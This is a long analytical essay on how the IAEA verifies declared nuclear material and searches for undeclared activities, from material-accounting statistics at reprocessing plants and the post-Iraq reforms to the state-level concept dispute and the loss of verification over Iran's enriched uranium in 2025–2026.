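Seals also help with the second finding behind the declared-material conclusion, that nobody used a declared plant for undeclared production. This finding matters most at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel but can be reconfigured to make weapons-grade material. In an article in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), David Swindle describes the approach that two inspectorates and six governments that owned or were building centrifuges agreed on in the early 1980s. Inspectors may visit a moderate-sized plant unannounced four to twelve times a year, and the operator must let them into the centrifuge halls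 within two hours. They compare the pipework with the declared design and measure radiation from the main pipes to check whether the gas inside contains more than 20% uranium-235. The two hours give the operator time to hide trade secrets, but the designers thought this was too short to remove all the evidence of illegal production.

It was a sensible compromise, but operators were slow to put it into practice. Seven years after the talks ended, Britain and Japan were only starting to use the pipe measurements, and the Dutch and German operators were still studying them.

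### When the books do not balance

Most discrepancies have ordinary explanations. Inspectors ask the operator to look for clerical errors, remeasure suspect items and search the equipment for hold-up (material left inside it). If the explanation is good enough, the IAEA closes the anomaly, and it does not affect the year's conclusion. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of plutonium fuel, collected cases in which this process took years.

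One of them was a plant at Tokaimura in Japan that made reactor fuel from plutonium. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the insides of the glove boxes. It worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on an instrument to measure the powder in place, but the results were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994, MUF had reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium. Even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, a 15% uncertainty came to about 10 kilograms, more than one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore could not use these measurements to rule out a diversion.

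The Agency asked the operator to cut open the glove boxes and recover the powder. The operator refused until 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the dispute public. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kilograms. Most of the missing plutonium had evidently been in the plant all along. The Agency took years to establish this, though it aimed to have an answer within a month for such material.

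The reprocessing plant at the same site, which separated plutonium from spent fuel, had a larger gap. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than expected from estimates for the incoming fuel. A few months later it reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, attributing 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, because plutonium in waste and cladding is very hard to measure. His doubt seems fair, but a poor estimate of the plutonium in the incoming fuel could also explain much of the gap, even if none went missing.

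### The objection from large plants

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, that such problems were inherent in the method. At a large plant that handles plutonium in bulk, measurement error alone is much larger than the amount inspectors are supposed to detect.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, takes stock once a year and has an overall measurement error of 1%. The standard error of MUF is then 80 kilograms. The Agency has to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest years, it has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. To push MUF past that threshold with 95% probability, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

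3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Miller's own figure for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms.

If someone took a single significant quantity (8 kilograms), the chance of an alarm in this test would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman suggests that the Agency should accept more false alarms, much as travellers accepted stricter airport security after the attacks of September 2001. For a plant like this one, more false alarms would not help much. With the threshold at one standard error, about 16% of years without diversion would cause an alarm, and the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would fall only to about 212 kilograms. Even if half of all years without diversion caused an alarm, that loss would still be about 132 kilograms. The test improves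 substantially only if the measurements get better or the operator takes stock more often.

The objection applies to few facilities. A typical power reactor holds fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so its MUF should be zero. In 2005 Rokkasho, then in start-up testing, was the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. But such a plant separates enough plutonium each year for hundreds of bombs, so an undetected loss would matter most there.

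### Can better methods fill the gap?

James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing, argued for better methods in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can Be Effective", published in the same issue of the American Physical Society's journal. He thought that the safeguards of 1990 were not effective but could be, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

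Lovett agreed that one balance a year could not detect 8 kilograms missing from 8,000, but he thought the official figures were out of date. The Agency was still judging a large plant against an accountancy goal of 250 kilograms, based on the measurement capabilities of the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s it had decided not to update the goal, because a stricter one would have penalised operators for measuring well. Lovett put the achievable error at about 0.3%, which would lower the goal to about 75 kilograms.

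His main proposal was near-real-time accounting, in which the operator draws up a balance every few days instead of once a year. The example plant handles about 154 kilograms of plutonium a week, so a 1% error is only about 1.5 kilograms. Multiplying that by 3.29 gives about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. The real figure is higher because the operator also has to estimate how much plutonium is inside the plant at the start and end of each week.

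A full stocktaking takes about a week, as Lyman points out, so nobody can do one every week. Lovett proposed estimating the stock while the plant is running. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks, where instruments can measure the volume and concentration of the liquid. The operator can estimate the rest from the concentration of the liquid fed into the process.

Frequent balances also help detect slow theft. A loss of 150 grams a week would be well within the error of any single weekly balance, but a statistical test on 40 or 50 consecutive balances can show whether the running total of MUF has started to climb. Random errors partly cancel out over that many balances, but a badly calibrated instrument that is wrong in the same direction every week can produce a trend that looks just like theft.

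Lovett cited an estimate that near-real-time accounting, even with the old 1% error, could give credible assurance down to 18 kilograms for a single week and 24 kilograms over a year. Both figures were more than ten times better than annual accounting at the same error, but they were still two to three times the significant quantity. By extrapolation, he expected the method to reach 8 kilograms with errors of 0.3%.

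Fifteen years later, Lyman found little sign that plants had achieved this. In 2001 the IAEA still expected a measurement error of 1% at a reprocessing plant. Lyman's best example is the British plant Thorp, which was under the safeguards of Euratom, the European inspectorate. In 2001 its operator and Euratom had declared that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months, releasing liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's safeguards department was the first to notice a problem, but only after about eight months. According to the operator's own review, the accounting system had not been designed to track material in anything close to real time.

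Thorp is strong evidence against relying on the accounts alone, and modest evidence for containment and surveillance, the other half of the reply to Miller. The 190 kilograms had leaked from a pipe and stayed inside the plant. To steal plutonium, a person has to get it out of a heavily shielded building through one of a few exits, and seals, cameras and independent instruments can monitor those exits even if the material balance is inaccurate. Lovett wanted several layers of such instruments, partly because inspectors cannot safely enter many areas of a reprocessing plant.

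It is hard to say how much assurance this adds. MUF has a standard error, but there is no similar measure for a set of cameras. Their value depends on whether the designers thought of every way to remove material, whether anyone tampered with the equipment, and how far the host cooperates. Lyman quotes the designers of the Rokkasho system, who called "open and full cooperation" between the Agency, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success. The IAEA also shares a laboratory with the operator at that plant to save money. These arrangements probably work well in a country that has no wish to cheat, but safeguards are also supposed to work in countries that do.

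Miller was right about annual accounting at large plants. The reply is plausible for a plant with modern instruments and a cooperative operator, but the public evidence does not show that inspectors could detect a diversion as small as 8 kilograms there.

### What the conclusion leaves out

The standard sentence about declared material includes none of these numbers. In the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2019, for example, the Secretariat gives no MUF, margin of error or probability that inspectors would have noticed a loss.

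The Secretariat shares some of the figures, but only with the state concerned. The standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements requires the Agency to state, for each material balance area, how much material was unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Hibbs and colleagues point out in a footnote that these technical conclusions are different from the conclusions in the yearly Safeguards Statement. Other governments see only the Statement's one-sentence conclusion.

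For each state with a customised safeguards approach, the Secretariat sets performance targets, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. It records the chosen probabilities in internal documents. By the end of 2019 it had developed customised approaches for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements. The restricted report for that year also has tables of safeguards activities by state. The Board can see from these how much work the inspectors did, but not how likely they were to find a diversion.

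Keeping the targets secret stops a state from estimating its odds of being caught at a given store, but it also hides weaknesses from the governments that pay for inspections. The public could at least see from the accountancy goal of 250 kilograms how little the annual balance could detect at a large plant. Lyman found that the Agency had dropped the term for this goal from its revised criteria of 1991 and its glossary of 2001, and he suspects embarrassment was one reason.

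According to Lovett, the inspectors largely wrote their own criteria, based on what they could achieve with their resources, and revised them every year. When money was short, they lowered the criteria, met them, and again reported that safeguards were effective. The Board heard every year that the system worked, so it saw little reason to pay for a better one.

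## How does the IAEA conclude that nothing undeclared exists, and how reliable is that?

To reach the broader conclusion, the IAEA must look across a whole country for nuclear material and activities that the government has not declared. Inspectors have no list of undeclared sites to check, so the methods in the previous section cover only part of the work. The IAEA began searching this way after it missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

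### What changed after Iraq

Iraq had a CSA in the 1980s, and inspectors checked the material and facilities it had declared. The Safeguards Statements of those years reported a general clean result that covered Iraq's declared material along with other states'.

Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991 after the Gulf War. That July the Director General reported to the Board that Iraq had failed to declare nuclear material, and the Board condemned Iraq's non-compliance. In September the Board learned of further omissions and had the matter reported to the Security Council.

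Inspectors had missed the programme because they evaluated each declared facility separately. They looked for undeclared production only at declared sites, mainly at research reactors. Nobody was searching the rest of the country, so finding nothing at the declared sites was no evidence about what existed elsewhere.

This was a habit that the law did not require. When governments negotiated the standard text for CSAs, one proposed limiting inspections to the material a state had reported. The others rejected this and gave the Agency responsibility for all peaceful nuclear material.

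The Board therefore did not need to change the agreements after 1991. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) lists the Board's decisions over the next two years. The Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to ensure that all peaceful nuclear material was under safeguards, and asked states to supply the designs of new facilities earlier and to report more of their nuclear trade voluntarily.

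An early test came in 1992, when inspectors compared North Korea's first declaration with their own findings and noticed inconsistencies that suggested the declaration was incomplete. The Agency asked to visit two more sites, and in February 1993 the Board called this access essential and urgent. North Korea refused, and the Agency could not force it to let inspectors in.

At the end of 1993 the Secretariat began a reform project called Programme 93+2. It sorted its proposals into those that existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling and the use of satellite images, and those that might need new legal authority. The Board accepted the first group in 1995. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

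### Routes to a weapon

For every state with a safeguards agreement in force, the Secretariat has a state evaluation group, led by the officer responsible for that country. The group plans the year's work, collects the results and recommends a conclusion. For a state with a CSA, the group starts by working out how that state could obtain material for a weapon, a method called acquisition path analysis.

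In its 2014 paper for the Board, the IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. One route to plutonium would have four steps.

| Step | Place | How inspectors could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium from the conversion plant | Declared | Accounting and inspections |
| Make the uranium into targets for the reactor | Undeclared | Environmental samples, scientific papers, visits under the AP |
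| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared | Inspections of the reactor |
| Separate the plutonium from the targets | Undeclared | Environmental samples, scientific papers, visits under the AP |

The right-hand column draws on Hibbs and colleagues, who point out that inspectors already had well-tested methods for the first and third steps. The search for the other two was new.

The state has to complete all four steps unnoticed, so inspectors need to detect only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 50% chance of noticing each step at a declared site and a 10% chance of noticing each hidden step. If two steps take place at declared sites, two are hidden, and the chances are independent, the state goes undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 20%. A state that hid all four steps would go undetected about 66% of the time. Inspections at declared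 sites therefore help find undeclared activities, but only if the state uses those sites.

The group ranks the routes and sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting undeclared separation of plutonium. It then chooses measures to meet these objectives. The analysis covers the steps up to obtaining nuclear material and excludes warhead design, although the Agency follows up credible signs of weapons work and informs the Board.

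### What the evaluators look at

Evaluators compare states' declarations with each other and with outside records. If two countries run a joint research project, both should have declared it. If a hospital database lists a radiotherapy machine that may contain depleted uranium shielding, evaluators can check whether that uranium is in the country's accounts.

A declaration also lets inspectors check for contradictions with other evidence. The IAEA's paper mentions a satellite image that shows buildings missing from the state's site map, and a scientific article about experiments with material missing from the inventory. Neither would prove much on its own, but in both cases the Agency would ask the state for an explanation or a correction.

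With an AP in force, inspectors can also visit any building on a nuclear site, as well as uranium mines, waste stores and factories that make sensitive equipment. These visits are known as complementary access. The protocol also simplifies the approval of inspectors and gives them multiple-entry visas. Without these, a government that had to issue a visa for each trip would know when inspectors were coming.

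On such visits inspectors may take environmental samples. Laboratories study individual dust particles in them, and analysts use computer models to compare the results with the processes the state declared. Particles of highly enriched uranium at a site that declared only natural uranium would be a serious inconsistency. Analysts first check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere before asking the state to explain.

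Sampling works well once inspectors are in roughly the right place, but they need other information to find it. Satellite images can help, and by 2014 the Agency had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers. Its staff also read scientific journals, patent databases, trade figures and company websites. These sources are more likely to reveal a large construction project than a small laboratory inside an ordinary building.

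Other governments may volunteer information, including intelligence and details of export licences they have refused. The Agency told its Board in 1991 that it was using such information on Iraq. A tip can reveal a site that no other source would.

These tips can also be wrong. The IAEA reports that some proved credible and accurate while others did not, so its staff look for independent confirmation and approach the state concerned before doing anything else. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a collection of papers from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, describes a similar limit, under which the Agency may use outside information to decide where to look but must base its conclusions on its own findings.

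This rule protects a country from a false accusation, but it does less to make the search even-handed, because governments with good intelligence services choose which tips to pass on and are unlikely to send many about their allies.

### From the evaluation to the conclusion

The group writes up its findings in a state evaluation report. The group's division reviews the report, and the division's director approves it. A committee of the safeguards department then examines the report while a separate section checks its quality. The committee makes a recommendation to the Director General, who reports the conclusions to the Board.

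These layers should catch careless work and stop one analyst's opinion from deciding the result. In 2019 the IAEA also expanded peer review of the groups' annual plans and reports. But the reviewers work for the same Secretariat and rely on the same information, so they can find a mistake in the reasoning about a suspicious building but can't find a building that nobody has noticed.

The conditions for the broader conclusion include visits under the AP "as necessary" but set no minimum number of visits or samples, and the Secretariat decides how many are enough.

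### Waiting for the broader conclusion

The first two states received the broader conclusion for 1999, two years after the Board approved the model protocol. *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (Shimizu, 2026), a Japanese diplomat's speech to the Board, reports that Japan has received it every year since 2004. Japan therefore waited at most seven years after the model protocol was approved.

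Others have waited much longer. Morocco had an AP in force in 2019, when it was one of 62 states with an unfinished evaluation, and it waited at least five years before receiving its first broader conclusion, for 2024. The United Arab Emirates was in the same group in 2019 and has since received the broader conclusion at least four times. Benin, Mexico, Thailand and Vanuatu were waiting in 2019 and still waiting in 2023.

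Outsiders can seldom tell why a state is still waiting. In its report for 2019, the IAEA describes late declarations, slow answers to questions, and national nuclear regulators too weak to collect the information as common difficulties, but it doesn't link them to particular waiting countries. A state with few nuclear activities may also be a low priority for a busy Secretariat. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that a country is hiding something.

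### Fewer inspections afterwards

A state that receives the broader conclusion usually moves to integrated safeguards, with lighter checks at its declared sites. In 2019, integrated safeguards applied in all but two of the 69 states with the broader conclusion, Jordan and Turkey.

The reduction also affects which routes to a weapon the Agency watches. In its 2013 paper, the IAEA says the plan for a state with the broader conclusion may cover only selected technical objectives on selected routes in a given year, while the yearly plan for any other state with a CSA must include activities for every objective on every plausible route. The Agency gives priority to material that could go directly into a weapon and keeps what it considers appropriate coverage of the rest.

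The 2014 paper has figures for how the Agency divided its money between three groups of states with a CSA.

| Group | States | Share of all safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| AP in force, no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| No AP in force | 55 | About 2% | More than 20% |

For the same amount of material, the Agency was spending about 15 times as much on states without an AP as on states under integrated safeguards. This exaggerates the difference in scrutiny, because each country has some fixed costs and much of the material in the first group was probably in reactor fuel, which is fairly cheap to check. The group without an AP also included Iran, whose enrichment plants needed a lot of attention. Still, the savings were large enough to give the Secretariat a financial reason to draw the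 broader conclusion for states with big nuclear industries. These figures contain no evidence that this influenced any decision.

A government could pass its first evaluation honestly and start a hidden programme some years later, when inspectors visit less often and check fewer routes. But by then the Agency would have years of images, samples and declarations to compare against, so a new building or a change in research would be easier to spot. Inspectors also make more use of random and unannounced visits in countries under this lighter inspection, so the remaining inspections are harder to plan around.

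### How a state can lose it

The Secretariat re-evaluates each broader conclusion every year. Renewal is common, but not automatic.

Libya was the state that lost the broader conclusion in the report for 2019, as Tariq Rauf noted, and the IAEA's own lists of countries support this. Libya was among the 53 states under integrated safeguards in the 2014 paper. In the report for 2019, it is absent from the integrated safeguards list and appears in the group whose evaluation was unfinished. That group grew from 59 states to 62 that year, which matches the addition of Libya and two states with new additional protocols.

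The report's summary does not explain why Libya's category changed. If the Secretariat had found an indication of undeclared material, it would have had to reflect this in the Safeguards Statement. Instead, it reported that the evaluation for Libya and 61 other states was still in progress. Formally, the Agency had stopped vouching for the absence of undeclared activities in Libya without claiming that there were any.

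A state can therefore lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong, as Ukraine later did when war kept inspectors from some of its material.

### What is "no indication" worth?

A finding of "no indication" is only as reliable as the search behind it. A calculation with invented inputs shows how much the quality of the search matters.

Suppose that 2% of countries of a certain kind have a hidden programme, and that the search produces a false alarm in 5% of the countries that have none. Among 1,000 countries of this kind, 20 have a programme and 980 do not. The search produces a false alarm in 49 of those 980 and finds nothing in the other 931.

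If the search detects 60% of programmes, it finds 12 and misses 8. A total of 939 countries then have a clean result, and 8 of them are hiding something:

8 / (8 + 931) ≈ 0.9%

If the search detects only 10% of programmes, it finds 2 and misses 18:

18 / (18 + 931) ≈ 1.9%

Finding nothing in the better search cuts the estimated chance of a hidden programme by more than half, while finding nothing in the poor one barely changes it. The Secretariat would report both results in the same sentence.

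| Share of programmes the search detects | Chance of a programme after a clean result | Chance of a programme after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 60% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 27% |

In the top row, the search is as likely to raise an alarm in an innocent country as in a guilty one, so its result doesn't help distinguish them.

The last column helps to explain why the Agency is so slow to accuse anyone. Even if a search detected 90% of programmes, almost three out of four of its alarms would be false, because innocent countries far outnumber those with programmes. It therefore makes sense to ask the state about an odd particle or an unexplained building before treating it as evidence of a breach. But if the Secretariat accepts explanations too easily, it will detect fewer programmes as well as raise fewer false alarms.

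Each clean year adds some assurance, but less than it would if each search were independent of the last. Five independent yearly searches, each with a 60% chance of success, would leave a programme only a 1% chance of escaping detection. In practice, a hidden workshop that no satellite analyst recognises this year will probably look just as ordinary next year. Repeated searches help most when inspectors change their methods or get new information.

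No one outside the Agency knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, and probably no one inside does either. For declared facilities, the Safeguards Criteria, the Agency's standard checklist of inspection activities, set the required chance of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, the IAEA writes that it will specify the level of effort only in "more general terms".

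Any single percentage for the chance of finding an undeclared laboratory would be mostly guesswork. Inspectors can calculate how many containers they need to measure in a store of 400, but they have no equivalent list of the places in a country where someone might have put a laboratory. The chance of finding it also depends on its size, how carefully the government hides it and whether anyone reveals it.

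That is a fair defence of not publishing a number, but it also limits what readers can learn from the conclusion. The Agency aims for what it calls credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible. It could say more about the effort behind that assurance, such as how many visits, samples and images a typical evaluation uses, without claiming to know the odds.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

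Planning safeguards around the whole country gives the Secretariat more discretion than checking each facility in the same way. Some member states came to see that discretion as a threat.

Under the Safeguards Criteria, the type of facility and the material in it determined what inspectors did and how often. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Two countries with the same kind of reactor could therefore expect much the same inspections. From 2001, the Agency began writing a separate approach for each state with the broader conclusion. In its report for 2004, the Agency called this practice the state-level concept and announced that it would extend it to all other states with a CSA.

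The argument broke out in 2012. Hibbs and colleagues report that several states complained that they had never received a clear description of the concept. Some feared that it would lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions, and were particularly concerned about its use of state-specific factors and information from other governments. NTI names Russia as one of the countries whose questions started the debate, and quotes its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as saying in 2019 that safeguards must remain "unbiased and depoliticised".

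The Secretariat answered with its 2013 paper. When that raised more questions, it held six technical meetings and 17 bilateral ones between January and July 2014, then issued the longer supplementary paper.

The IAEA promised that the state-level concept would create no new rights or obligations. A state without an Additional Protocol would not have to provide the information or access that such a protocol requires. The IAEA would only adjust how often and how thoroughly it used the measures that each agreement already allowed.

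It also gave a complete list of the factors it would consider:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the current safeguards conclusion
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its system for nuclear accounting
- the Agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation on safeguards
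- the Agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state

The Secretariat maintained that these were matters of fact and that it would not use them to grade states or bring in political considerations. Cooperation, for example, included sending correct reports on time and helping to resolve anomalies, but not voting with the West.

Finally, it argued that a common procedure would keep treatment fair, because every state with the same type of agreement would go through the same steps, even if the resulting inspections differed. The old checklist had also encouraged inspectors to complete the listed activities without asking whether they achieved their purpose.

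This reply deals well with the legal objection but less well with the need for judgement. Whether a report arrived on time is a fact, but somebody still has to decide how much a late report should matter, which routes to a weapon are plausible, and which unanswered questions amount to a concern. A common procedure makes these decisions more consistent without removing them.

The facility-based system that the critics prefer also had a poor record. Under it, inspectors made their usual visits to Iraq's declared sites and searched nowhere else. An agency with a limited budget must choose where to look for hidden activities, and treating every country identically would mean devoting as much effort to countries with no nuclear industry as to those with enrichment plants.

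In 2015 the General Conference, in which all member states sit, called for state-level safeguards to follow existing agreements strictly and for the Secretariat to consult each state when developing an approach for it. This settled the immediate dispute, but five years later the experts in the Russian–American dialogue still had similar concerns. Some worried that the approaches could include subjective criteria, and they called for measurable targets, including well-described ones for detecting undeclared activities. Both Russian and American participants were frustrated with how the Secretariat had explained the state-level concept.

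The participants often did not divide by nationality. Former IAEA staff from both countries tended to agree with each other, sometimes against former diplomats from either country. So the demand for clearer standards was not just a Russian attempt to weaken the inspectors. The participants suggested a fuller yearly report and reviving a classified technical report that the Agency had discontinued. Several also raised the idea of a "safeguards auditor".

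The Agency had by then started to respond, announcing a project in July 2019 to standardise how its groups assess a state's key capabilities and to define better performance targets. Hibbs and colleagues argue that the Agency could also safely describe how it reviews evaluations and draws conclusions, because these processes are not particularly sensitive. That seems right, since a government could use the detection target for a given store of nuclear material to plan a theft, but would gain little from knowing how a committee checks a report.

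### Has a broader conclusion ever been wrong?

No country is publicly known to have run a hidden weapons programme while it held the broader conclusion. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria, the best-known cases of undeclared nuclear work, did not hold the conclusion when that work came to light.

This record is good, but it is weak evidence that the search works. An AP is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has reason to refuse one. The states with the broader conclusion were therefore probably less likely than average to have a hidden programme, even before anyone inspected them. If only 2% of them had one, as in the invented example, an agency that gave them all the conclusion without searching would still be right 98% of the time.

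The number of countries is also small. If every false conclusion had been exposed and none of the 75 current ones was wrong, the record would still be compatible with an underlying error rate of up to about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This standard calculation treats the 75 as independent cases of the same kind. If only half of all errors ever came to light, the limit would be about 8%. Both figures are well above the 2% in the example, so a spotless record would not show whether the IAEA had searched well or not at all.

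The Agency's discoveries are better evidence. In its 2014 paper, the IAEA reports that evaluating all the information about a state had "in a number of cases" led it to material and activities that the state should have declared. This directly supports the method and is a clear improvement on the 1980s, when the Agency did not search outside declared sites. But the passage does not give the number of cases or name the countries, and the Agency cannot count the cases it missed.

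An error could also stay hidden for a long time. In 1985 Romania's communist government separated a small amount of plutonium without declaring it. The Agency reported the case to its Board in 1992, after the post-communist government disclosed it. Romania was under the older and weaker system, so the case is weak evidence of how well today's inspectors would do. But it suggests that some false conclusions would come to light only after a change of government, and most countries with the broader conclusion have held it for less than 25 years.

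## What does it mean when the IAEA cannot reach a conclusion?

When the Secretariat has too little evidence for a conclusion, it declines to draw one. It is then reporting the limits of its evidence, neither accusing the state of diverting material nor clearing it. This is far more common than a wrong conclusion caused by inspectors missing a hidden programme.

For 2025, conclusions were missing for four different reasons.

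| Why there was no conclusion for 2025 | Where | What would make one possible |
|---|---|---|
| No CSA in force | Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia | The state brings its agreement into force |
| SQP on the original text | 11 states | The state adopts the revised text or rescinds the protocol |
| Inspectors lost access to material they had verified before | Iran, for material at the facilities struck in June 2025 | Iran reports on the material and lets inspectors check it |
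| The Agency applies no safeguards in the country | North Korea | The government lets inspectors return |

### Missing and outdated agreements

Without a CSA the IAEA has no right to inspect all of a state's nuclear material, but nearly all NPT states now have one in force. Timor-Leste brought its agreement into force in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. Only Equatorial Guinea has yet to do so, and the Board has already approved its agreement. None of these countries has a nuclear industry, so the missing conclusions are mostly an unfinished legal matter.

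The 11 states with an original-text SQP do have an agreement, but the protocol suspends the parts that a conclusion depends on. The IAEA explains in a footnote that these states need not send it an initial report on all their nuclear material, and that its right to carry out verification there is also suspended. Without the initial report, inspectors have no opening inventory to audit.

This makes it odd that these states used to receive a conclusion. As late as 2023, the Secretariat concluded that their "declared nuclear material" had remained in peaceful activities, although they never had to submit an initial declaration. If they had little or no nuclear material, the conclusion was probably true, but the Agency had hardly checked it.

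The Agency's other reason for the change is the time that has passed since 2005. This has little to do with evidence, because the limits on what the Agency could learn were the same in 2010 as in 2024. Presumably it waited to give governments time to adopt the new text, which takes only an exchange of letters, and then withdrew the conclusion partly to press those that had not adopted it.

The pressure may have worked. By the Agency's counts, the number of states with the old text fell from 31 in 2020 to 19 in mid-2024, about three a year. In the next 18 months, as the Agency stopped drawing conclusions for these states, the number fell by eight, more than five a year. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and Saudi Arabia, one of the eight, had its own reasons for giving up the protocol.

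### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the Agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Agency initially kept its inspectors away for their safety. It stopped inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors.

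On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Director General Grossi that Iran would adopt "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility, according to the IAEA's account that September. Moving uranium to protect it from bombs would be an obvious precaution, but to an outsider it would look much like the first step of a diversion.

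On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. From then on, Iranian policy kept inspectors out as well.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Of this, 9,040.5 kilograms was in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The most worrying part is the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which contains about

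440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so this stock comes to

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The same calculation for the rest of the hexafluoride uses the 75-kilogram threshold for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg, at most) | Significant quantities (at most) |
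|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |

These are upper limits because the Agency gives each enrichment level as "up to". The 20% row is especially sensitive to this because uranium at exactly 20% counts as highly enriched, but just below that level the same stock would come to only about half a significant quantity.

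The amount Iran had in June 2025 is fairly certain. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the Agency estimated the other 8 from information Iran provided and past operating records. But inspectors don't know where the uranium is now or whether all of it remains.

On 30 July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran of the Agency's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium, which meant verification was already overdue. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that November, reported that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the declared material at the struck facilities. By November 2026 about 17 months had passed without a check.

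To restore its knowledge of the material, the Agency wants a special report from Iran and then access to verify it. Restoring that knowledge might be difficult even with full cooperation, because one significant quantity is only about 9.4% of the stock enriched to 60%. If the strikes scattered or buried more than that where nobody can measure it, inspectors could find all the rest and still be unable to rule out that a significant quantity was missing.

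For a few months in late 2025, inspectors regained some access. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections and for the overdue report. By Iran's count, the Agency carried out 11 inspections between the end of August and 11 November, all at facilities the attacks had not hit. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

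In a letter on 29 January 2026, the Agency warned Iran that it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted unless Iran provided declarations and reports on the struck facilities, and access to verify them. The date suggests that the Secretariat was working on its 2025 evaluation at the time. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

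Four days later the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran repeated its position and said the complex had been illegally attacked. The vehicles could have been there to move uranium, clear rubble or guard the entrance, and the Agency had no inspectors there to find out which.

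On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency stopped its inspections a second time. Since then it has reported visits only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026.

### The split finding for 2025

The Secretariat's finding on Iran in the SIR for 2025 reflected this uneven access. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The Secretariat drew the declared-material conclusion for the 13 facilities and the smaller location that the June attacks did not hit. It drew no conclusion about the declared material that was at seven other facilities when they were attacked.

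The positive half depended on visits that some later news reports overlook. By late February 2026, Newsday reported, Iran had given inspectors access at least once to every facility unaffected by the June 2025 strikes, except a power plant under construction at Karun. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) states that inspectors had visited Iran only once since the strikes, which the Agency's own reports contradict.

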